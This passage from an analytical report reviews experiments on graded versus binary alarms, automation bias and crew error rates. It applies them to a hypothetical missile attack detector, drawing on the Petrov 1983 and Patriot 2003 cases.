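Colcombe also lowered the alert's threshold between the first experiment and the second, which changed its errors per 80 aircraft from ten misses and ten false alarms to four misses and 16 false alarms. Colcombe writes in the dissertation's abstract that more false alarms worsened performance on the second task, tracking, but in the results tracking error fell by about 11%, and pilots became much better at telling conflicts from safe passes. Colcombe credits the better tracking to greater reliance,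 which means staying passive while an alarm is silent, as opposed to compliance, which is acting when it sounds. Eye tracking showed no change in how pilots divided their gaze between the two tasks, so Colcombe assumes that an alert with few misses freed mental capacity rather than viewing time. The lower threshold did seem to slow responses, but only with the graded alert, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Grading the alert therefore didn't remove this drawback of a low threshold, which may have affected only the graded version.

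This result may not generalise far, for two reasons. Colcombe stresses that graded alerts might help much more if pilots couldn't see the raw data. The orange level also marked a predicted distance of three or four miles, which isn't quite a likelihood. Wiczorek and Manzey make the same objection to a related journal article by Wickens and Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*.

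### Workload, reliability and the share of real targets

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether graded alarms are most useful when people are busy and have to choose which alerts to check. Sorkin and colleagues found a benefit only under high workload. *Using Signal Detection Theory to Examine the Effects of Workload* (Bustamante, 2005) tested 30 students and found that a graded alarm helped them respond to more true alerts at both low and high workload. In Colcombe's second experiment, harder tracking reduced pilots' accuracy more with the graded alert than with the binary one.

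The share of alerts that are real seems to matter more. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, gave 40 students a simulated flight with engine alarms that they could acknowledge or ignore. For half of them, engine malfunctions had a probability of 10%, and for the other half 90%. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 means no ability to tell true alarms from false ones, the results were:

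| Probability of a malfunction | Binary alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the 90% condition, the students acknowledged practically every alarm, so grading the alarms could make little difference. In the 10% condition, only the graded alarm gave them a basis for choosing which alarms to acknowledge. The effect is large, and that condition is more relevant to missile warning. Clark and Bustamante attribute the effect partly to the high workload, but every group had the same workload, so their data can't show whether it contributed. They measured only whether students acknowledged an alarm, not whether they then took the right action.

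A target that appears half the time leaves less room for improvement. In *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, Swanson (2010) had 115 undergraduates at the University of Illinois look for an abnormal "cell" among five irregular shapes. They knew that half the images contained one. Some had no aid, some had a binary aid that was right 84% of the time, and the rest had one of three graded aids that gave a neutral output on doubtful images. The graded aids were neutral on 18%, 36% or 53% of images and right on 90%, 94% or 96% of the others, respectively.

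People with an aid did better than people without one (r = 0.36). The graded aids did slightly better than the binary one, but the correlation was only 0.13 and could easily be chance. How often the aid abstained also made little difference. This fits the arithmetic in the previous section, where abstaining helps only if someone has better evidence for the doubtful cases, since these students had just two seconds to look at each image.

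The most recent experiment found that a graded alarm can do harm. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked students to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of subway baggage. Of these images, 30% contained a forbidden item. The software was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the students knew which. The table gives sensitivity (d′) for the software alone and for the students working with it.

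| Software's accuracy | Software alone | Student with binary alarm | Student with graded alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 1.8 | no significant difference from binary |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 2.4 | no significant difference from binary |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 2.8 | 1.87 |

With the most accurate software, students who used the graded alarm did worse than the software would have done alone. Zhou suggests that the extra levels gave them more chances to get confused when they could simply have followed the advice. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest more generally, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, that people may overrate their own ability or trust the alarm too little. When they see a message such as "possible safe", they may be more inclined to overrule software that performs better than they do.

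Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate software and binary alarms for more accurate software. Only the advice on binary alarms has statistical support. Graded alarms had their best average when the software was 80% accurate, but the differences between the three accuracy levels could have been chance. Each group had only six students. Zhou also analysed only 18 of the 21 students recruited and explains only one of the three exclusions, a student who had been less accurate than the software. That is a questionable reason to exclude someone from an experiment about whether people do worse than the software. The result at 90% is worth repeating with a larger sample before anyone uses it to design an alarm.

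### Which number to show

Even a plain percentage can mean several things. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, tested three of them on 60 students, who steered simulated drones while searching the drones' photographs for people. The students could see only one display at a time, so checking the photographs took time away from steering. A detector gave a "danger" alert when it found someone. Threats appeared in 30% of trials, but nobody told the students that.

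| What students learned about the detector | Figures for the less accurate version | Silences left unchecked, less accurate version | Silences left unchecked, more accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was right overall | 74% | 47% | 80% |
| How often an alert, and a silence, was right | 54% and 92% | 84% | 91% |
| How often it flagged a threat, and passed a non-threat | 87% and 69% | 38% | 60% |

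All the figures in a column of the table describe the same detector. Students who knew how often the detector was right when it stayed silent were much more willing to accept its silence without checking, so they steered better. Students who received only the hit rate (87%) and the share of non-threats passed (69%) had the lowest total scores. They would have needed the base rate and Bayes' rule to use those figures. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the detector, how they responded to alerts or how well they found threats.

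Du and colleagues go too far in calling 92% the best rate of reliance for a detector whose silences are right 92% of the time. Operators who checked a random eight of every 100 silences would find few of the eight missed threats. Checking every silence is better if the expected loss from a miss outweighs the effort of a check, and checking none is better otherwise. Encouraging reliance would also be risky in missile warning, because tests on single launches give less support for relying on silence than on any other output.

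The finding about hit rates is more useful because it gives experimental support for not showing a crew a detector's 99% hit rate on its own. Du and colleagues also cite other research in which people reasoned better with counts than with percentages. A crew might see "about 1 in 10,000 alarms like this is an attack" instead of "0.01%". Du and colleagues used only percentages and left that comparison to later work, so it is only a reasonable guess that counts would work better in alarm displays.

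### Words and colours

Words avoid false precision, but readers interpret them very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA had meant odds of about 65-35 in favour, but then discovered that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase had meant odds ranging from 20-80 to 80-20.

A fixed definition doesn't solve the problem if it describes only the software's confidence. In Zhou's experiment, "Danger" always meant that the system had confidently detected a forbidden item. The expected counts for each message show how much the actual chance of a forbidden item varied. The last column shows the results of Bayes' rule for the most accurate software, assuming one bag in 1,000 contains a forbidden item.

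| Message | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate | 90% accurate, one bag in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 69% | 77% | 89% | 2% |
| Warning | 41% | 44% | 43% | 0.2% |
| Possible safe | 20% | 20% | 22% | 0.07% |
| Safe | 9% | 5% | 2% | 0.004% |

"Warning" and "Possible safe" meant nearly the same thing in all three groups, but "Safe" was more than four times as likely to be wrong with the least accurate software as with the most accurate. A change in the base rate affects a label's meaning much more, so a label tied to a fixed sensor score would mean something different in a crisis than in peacetime.

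Colours have no agreed meaning in graded alarms. Green meant "possible signal" in the experiment by Sorkin and colleagues but "no fault" in Wiczorek and Manzey's. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction already uses green, yellow and red for sensor coverage. If an attack detector used the same colours, a crew could see a red mark for an unobserved area beside a red mark for a probable attack, and would have to remember which was which.

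How a display shows likelihood can also matter. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson in which people had to tell friendly soldiers from hostile ones. People did better when the display combined the likelihood with the identification than when it showed them separately, and better with a random mesh pattern than with a pie chart. But Fletcher and colleagues found that likelihood rings around simulated sonar returns didn't improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

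### How far these tasks are from missile warning

Some of these experiments used military tasks, such as sonar and combat identification, but none tested a missile warning crew. The participants closest to professional operators were Colcombe's student pilots, who had each flown about 100 hours, and the pilots in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, who were shown a system's changing confidence about icing on the aircraft. Du and colleagues list the icing experiment among those in which such information helped people judge how far to trust a system. The icing experiment was also one of the few to use a real neural network. Most of the others used simulated detectors with error rates set in advance, so the displayed confidence levels were as reliable as participants had been led to expect, whereas a real network's might be less reliable than its operators expect.

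The stakes were also tiny in the experiment by Zirk and colleagues, where a wrong decision cost five euro cents. A mistaken report of an attack could contribute to a nuclear launch, and nobody knows whether stakes that high would make people more careful with the alarm levels or more inclined to treat every alert as the worst case.

The rarity of targets makes the largest difference. Zirk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the share of students who responded to nearly every alarm rose from 8% to 90% as the share of true alarms rose from 50% to 90%. When fewer than 40% of alarms were true, many more students ignored nearly all of them. In peacetime, only 0.01% of the hypothetical attack detector's alarms are true, and even a score at the peak of its attack curve means only a 5% chance of an attack. Every level of a graded attack alarm could therefore fall in the range where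 many more students ignored nearly all alarms.

Students could also learn what each level meant. Wiczorek and Manzey had theirs practice on 60 containers, about 18 of them faulty at a 30% fault rate, and played a sound after each mistake. A warning crew can learn from experience how often each level turns out to be a real missile, but they have never seen a real attack at any level, so on that record a red alarm looks no more serious than an amber one.

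Exercises could simulate the attacks missing from crews' experience. But if half the alarms in an exercise are attacks, crews practice responding and also get used to alarms that are right half the time. Instructors would have to teach the response and the real base rate separately, then test whether crews could still apply both when an alarm sounded during an ordinary shift.

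## How miscalibration and overreliance change the whole system's error rates

Commanders hear about an alarm only after a crew has assessed it, so they need to know the combined error rates of the detector and the crew. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement for automated factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms. In their model, an automated monitor raises an alarm, and a person with some evidence of their own confirms or rejects it. The person and the machine see some of the same data, so some of their errors coincide.

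### Error rates for a detector and crew together

The system reports a false attack if the crew confirms a false alarm, or if the crew wrongly reports an attack while the detector is silent. It misses a real attack if the crew dismisses a true alarm, or if neither the detector nor the crew notices the attack. The combined rates are:

false alarm rate = F × a + (1 − F) × b

missed-detection rate = H × u + (1 − H) × v

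*F* is the detector's false alarm rate and *H* is its hit rate. The crew confirms a fraction *a* of false alarms and dismisses a fraction *u* of correct alarms. When the detector is silent, the crew reports an attack in a fraction *b* of cases with no attack and misses a fraction *v* of attacks.

An alarm should change how much further evidence the crew demands. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the best thresholds for the likelihood ratio of the crew's own evidence:

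threshold after an alarm = odds against attack × (harm of a false report / harm of a miss) × F / H

threshold after silence = odds against attack × (harm of a false report / harm of a miss) × (1 − F) / (1 − H)

The hypothetical attack detector has a false alarm rate (F) of 1% and a hit rate (H) of 99%. After an alarm, the crew should therefore accept other evidence 99 times weaker than it would need without a detector, and if there is no alarm, it should require evidence 99 times stronger.

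Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which a detector and a person each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1. The signal is present half the time, and a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm. Their thresholds imply these error rates:

| | False alarm rate | Missed-detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 42% | 21% |
| Person alone | 58% | 12% |
| Person with detector | 45% | 12% |

With the detector, the person raises about a fifth fewer false alarms and misses practically no more attacks. Combined sensitivity rises only to about 1.3, partly because a yes-or-no alarm discards information. If the detector's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is still 1, their combined sensitivity is at most about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing and can easily do harm by overruling the detector.

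The hypothetical attack detector has a sensitivity of 4.65. A crew probably can't improve much on that by looking at the same satellite picture again, but it can with a separate radar result.

Douer and Meyer (2019) turn this point into a measure of human responsibility in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They calculate the share of uncertainty about the person's choice that remains once the machine's output is known. A crew that confirmed every alarm and never reported an attack without one would score zero, even if several officers signed each report.

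### What a crew does to two false alarms a year

In the table below, the hypothetical detector raises two false alarms a year and the crew never reports an attack while the detector is silent. The crew's own error rates are assumptions.

| What the crew does | False alarms rejected | True alarms dismissed | False reports a year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on every alarm | 0% | 0% | 2 | 1% |
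| Checks every alarm | 95% | 2% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Accepts 37% of alarms unchecked | 60% | 1.3% | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| Ignores 18% of alarms | 96% | 20% | 0.08 | 21% |

The careful crew cuts false reports to one every ten years but triples the share of attacks missed. Even this is hard to achieve, because the crew's own evidence needs a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.7 to reject 95% of false alarms and only 2% of true ones.

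When a crew accepts 37% of alarms unchecked, its false reports rise eightfold and its missed attacks fall slightly, so an inspector who looked only at misses would think the crew had improved. Commanders could badly misjudge this crew's reports. With a crisis base rate of one attack per thousand events, the chance that a report of an attack is correct is 66% for the careful crew but only 20% for the overreliant crew.

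If repeated false alarms lead a crew to start ignoring some alarms, the share of attacks it misses rises from about 3% to about 21%, while false reports hardly fall. A crew that has lost trust in the detector would do better to raise its standard of evidence. If it checked every alarm but demanded so much evidence that it dismissed 20% of true ones, it would still miss 21% of attacks, but it would pass on a false alarm only about once in 230 years.

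Sorkin and Woods warn that designers usually choose the alarm threshold that works best for the machine alone, not for the machine and the person together. Suppose designers lower the attack detector's threshold so that it catches 99.9% of attacks and raises about twelve false alarms a year. If the extra alarms lead the crew to dismiss 3% of true alarms instead of 2%, the whole system misses 3.1% of attacks, slightly more than before, even though the detector itself misses fewer. The crew also has six times as many false alarms to check.

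How much the crew trusts the detector when it gives no alarm matters even more if, as in the earlier example, its hit rate falls from 99% in tests to 50% in a real attack. A crew that acts only on its alarms then misses 51% of attacks. If the crew also reports an attack whenever the earlier radar detector sounds on its own, the system misses only about 1.5% of attacks but makes about 0.2 extra false reports a year.

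### Overconfident displays and shared mistakes

A crew can check every alarm and still forward too many if it starts from too high a probability of attack. If the display overstates the odds of attack tenfold, a crew that trusts the display will accept evidence one-tenth as strong as it would otherwise require. The next table applies this to the careful crew, using the bell-curve model for the crew's own evidence.

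| Display overstates the odds of attack by | False alarms passed on | False reports a year | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.1 | 3.0% |
| A factor of 10 | 15% | 0.3 | 1.4% |
| A factor of 100 | 34% | 0.7 | 1.05% |
| A factor of a million | 98% | 2.0 | 1.0% |

The last row is more plausible than it looks, because it matches the earlier detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks if nobody corrects its output for the peacetime base rate. A crew that took the detector's "99%" literally would confirm nearly every false alarm, no matter how carefully it checked.

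The calculations so far assume that the crew's evidence is independent of the detector's. Suppose that one false alarm in five comes from something that misleads the crew too, such as a processing fault that affects every screen. The careful crew still rejects 95% of the other false alarms, but its false reports rise from 0.1 to about 0.5 a year.

Requiring a second crew to agree hardly helps if that crew sees the same screens. If the crews' errors were independent, false reports would fall to one every 200 years. With the shared fault, they fall only to one every 2.5 years. Meyer and Kuchar leave shared information out of their calculations and say this probably makes their estimates of the benefit too high.

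### How people adjust to false alarms and misses

People adjust their trust to a machine's record. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) includes a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. In those experiments, people were more likely to accept an alarm without checking when a larger share of alarms was true, and more likely to accept silence when silence was more reliable. They checked more when the automation performed worse. In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people used feedback after each trial to adjust their behaviour, which moved towards the calculated optimum.

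However, the adjustment is often too small. Meyer and Kuchar review experiments in which people gave too little weight to accurate aids and too much to worthless ones. In one group of experiments, people kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the state of the system. An inaccurate attack detector could therefore do more harm than its designers expect, and an accurate one could help less than they expect.

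Wickens and Colcombe tested whether false alarms reduce compliance, using the student pilots and aircraft alerts from the previous section. They measured compliance by how quickly pilots responded to conflicts the alert caught, and reliance by how slowly pilots responded to conflicts it missed.

Their abstract reports that compliance fell as the alert became more prone to false alarms, but the detailed results are mixed. Average response times did not change significantly. When the researchers lowered the threshold, compliance and reliance both rose with the binary alert but fell slightly with the graded alert. The lower threshold also reduced misses, which may have made the binary alert seem more trustworthy overall.

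This is weak support for the "cry wolf" effect, but the experiment hardly tested the effect's extreme form, because about 70% of alerts were still true after the change. Wickens and Colcombe caution against extending their results to systems where real events are very rare, as attacks are in missile warning.

A warning crew would also learn slowly from the detector's false alarms. If five crews share the watch, each would see one about every two and a half years. A crew would probably learn most about the equipment's reliability from false tracks, which are far more common, or from exercises.

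### Automation bias in security decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how people use such advice in a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some identifying features hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered advice, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either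 extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Describing the algorithm as well tested raised the rate of changed answers by only about two percentage points.

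The switching rates are better evidence of who listens to a machine than of who relies on it too much, though, because changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias. People averaged only 53% correct in the practice rounds, where guessing would have given 50%. Someone who was guessing had little to lose by accepting advice, especially from an adviser described as well tested.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a more direct measure. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups did the same task, and the main comparison used the easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

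When the algorithm's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made practically no difference to the public.

This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets had more background in AI and did better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). They also took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. The gap remained after statistical controls for AI background and practice scores, but other differences between the groups may explain it.

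Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That comparison looks unsound because the number of trials matches the total expected for all easy rounds with an algorithm, not just those where the advice contradicted the person's first answer. The 45% therefore probably includes many trials in which the person was already right and had no reason to switch.

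The experiment also had no equivalent of a missile warning crew overlooking an attack because the detector gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act without a prompt.

### Petrov in 1983 and the Patriot crews in 2003

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on watch at a warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported an American missile launch. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches. His instructions were to pass on such warnings, but he told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when no missiles had landed.

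Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. According to Physics Today, he later said the main one was that it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to involve far more. He told the BBC that other observers had seen no missiles, although the rules treated their reports only as supporting evidence. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so easily.

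Petrov knew the warning software better than most officers on watch would have. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He thought that a colleague with a purely military education would have reported an attack.

The many checks probably gave much less protection than the same number of independent checks would have. An analysis on armscontrol.ru suggests that the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up near the autumn equinox, so that clouds reflected sunlight like mirrors. If all the checks used the same satellite's data, the same reflection could have passed them all. The five reported launches would not have been independent evidence either.

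Petrov's decision shows that a person with outside evidence can catch a false alarm that the system reports with high confidence, but not how often crews do so. One correct rejection is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crew that rejects only 5% of false alarms. An officer who dismissed every alert would also have been right that night, but would miss any real attack.

It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a war. The Soviet Union had built its strategic forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a report of an attack from him would not necessarily have led to a launch. Petrov later put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. If that was his estimate at the time, reporting both the alert and his doubts would have been better than reporting a malfunction, because a 50% chance of attack is far above the threshold for a precaution such as a conference call.

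In 2003, Patriot air defence units shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine errors, in which established practice favoured the automated settings.

This suggests that overreliance can come from an organisation's procedures as well as from an operator's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues warn that rules that make troops rely too heavily on an algorithm could cause harm even if no individual is biased. Better training for operators wouldn't correct such rules.

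The incidents can't show how often Patriot crews followed bad advice, because they don't include the times crews followed good advice or stopped a mistaken engagement. Unlike Petrov, Patriot crews were also fighting a war in which an incoming threat was far more likely, so trusting an alarm was more reasonable than it would have been in peacetime.

Overruling a machine can be just as deadly as relying on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress. A blanket rule to distrust automation would make such errors more likely.

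### Ways to reduce overreliance

Trainers could insert simulated events that the detector gets wrong, so that crews practise catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. That gives some reason to expect inserted errors to help, but it isn't a test of them on warning crews.

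Inserted events would also let supervisors measure the rates in Sorkin and Woods's model. A crew would have to reject about 60 simulated false alarms in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it rejects at least 95% of false alarms. It would have to confirm about 150 simulated attacks in a row to show, with the same confidence, that it dismisses no more than 2% of attacks. These figures apply to real events only if the crew treats simulated ones the same way.

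That condition is hard to meet safely. If trainers inserted one unannounced simulated attack a month, six of every seven alarms would be drills, and an officer might mistake a real attack for a drill. Announcing the drills might make crews check more carefully than usual. Putting test events into live computers could also repeat the 1979 accident, so a separate training console seems better, even though it makes the measurements less realistic.

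Another remedy is to have crew members record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that encourage critical thinking and independent checking. Participants in both aircraft experiments answered before seeing the advice, but neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether the order helps. Cadets still switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of the cases where the algorithm was wrong, so the procedure doesn't eliminate automation bias.

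In the hypothetical example, the procedure would cut false reports from 0.8 to 0.1 a year if it stopped a crew from accepting 37% of alarms unchecked. But it could also make people stick with a wrong first answer when the detector is right. To save time, one officer in a warning centre could assess the sensor data without seeing the detector's result while another read the result. A submarine-launched missile might still leave too little time.

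Raw data would give that officer something to assess. In 1980, displays fed directly by the sensors helped officers recognise the false attack that a faulty chip had produced. Raw data is less useful when it contains the same error as the detector's input, as a satellite image full of reflected sunlight would. A separate sensor would then help more than checking the first one again.

Crews may also choose to give up access to data when software seems reliable. Zhou tested a mode that hid every baggage image the software judged safe. With the 90% accurate version, this would hide about three of every 30 forbidden items. Students using that version nevertheless gave the mode the highest average ratings on every measure of trust, although only the ratings of perceived reliability differed significantly between alarm types. The experiment was small, so the evidence is tentative and the risk needs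 further testing.

Feedback on past alarms has better experimental support, because Schuler's participants used it to correct their behaviour. Those who were also told how reliable the automation was adjusted slightly faster. But the participants learned from both true and false alarms, while a warning crew's operational alarms of attack have all been false. From that record, the crew would learn to dismiss alarms without ever seeing what happens when they dismiss a true one.

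A warning centre could make the feedback more useful by reporting separately whether past alarms came from real missiles and whether those missiles were part of an attack. The first record would help crews judge the sensors because it contains both successes and failures. The second lacks that mix, so supervisors would have to add simulation results and clearly label them as simulated.
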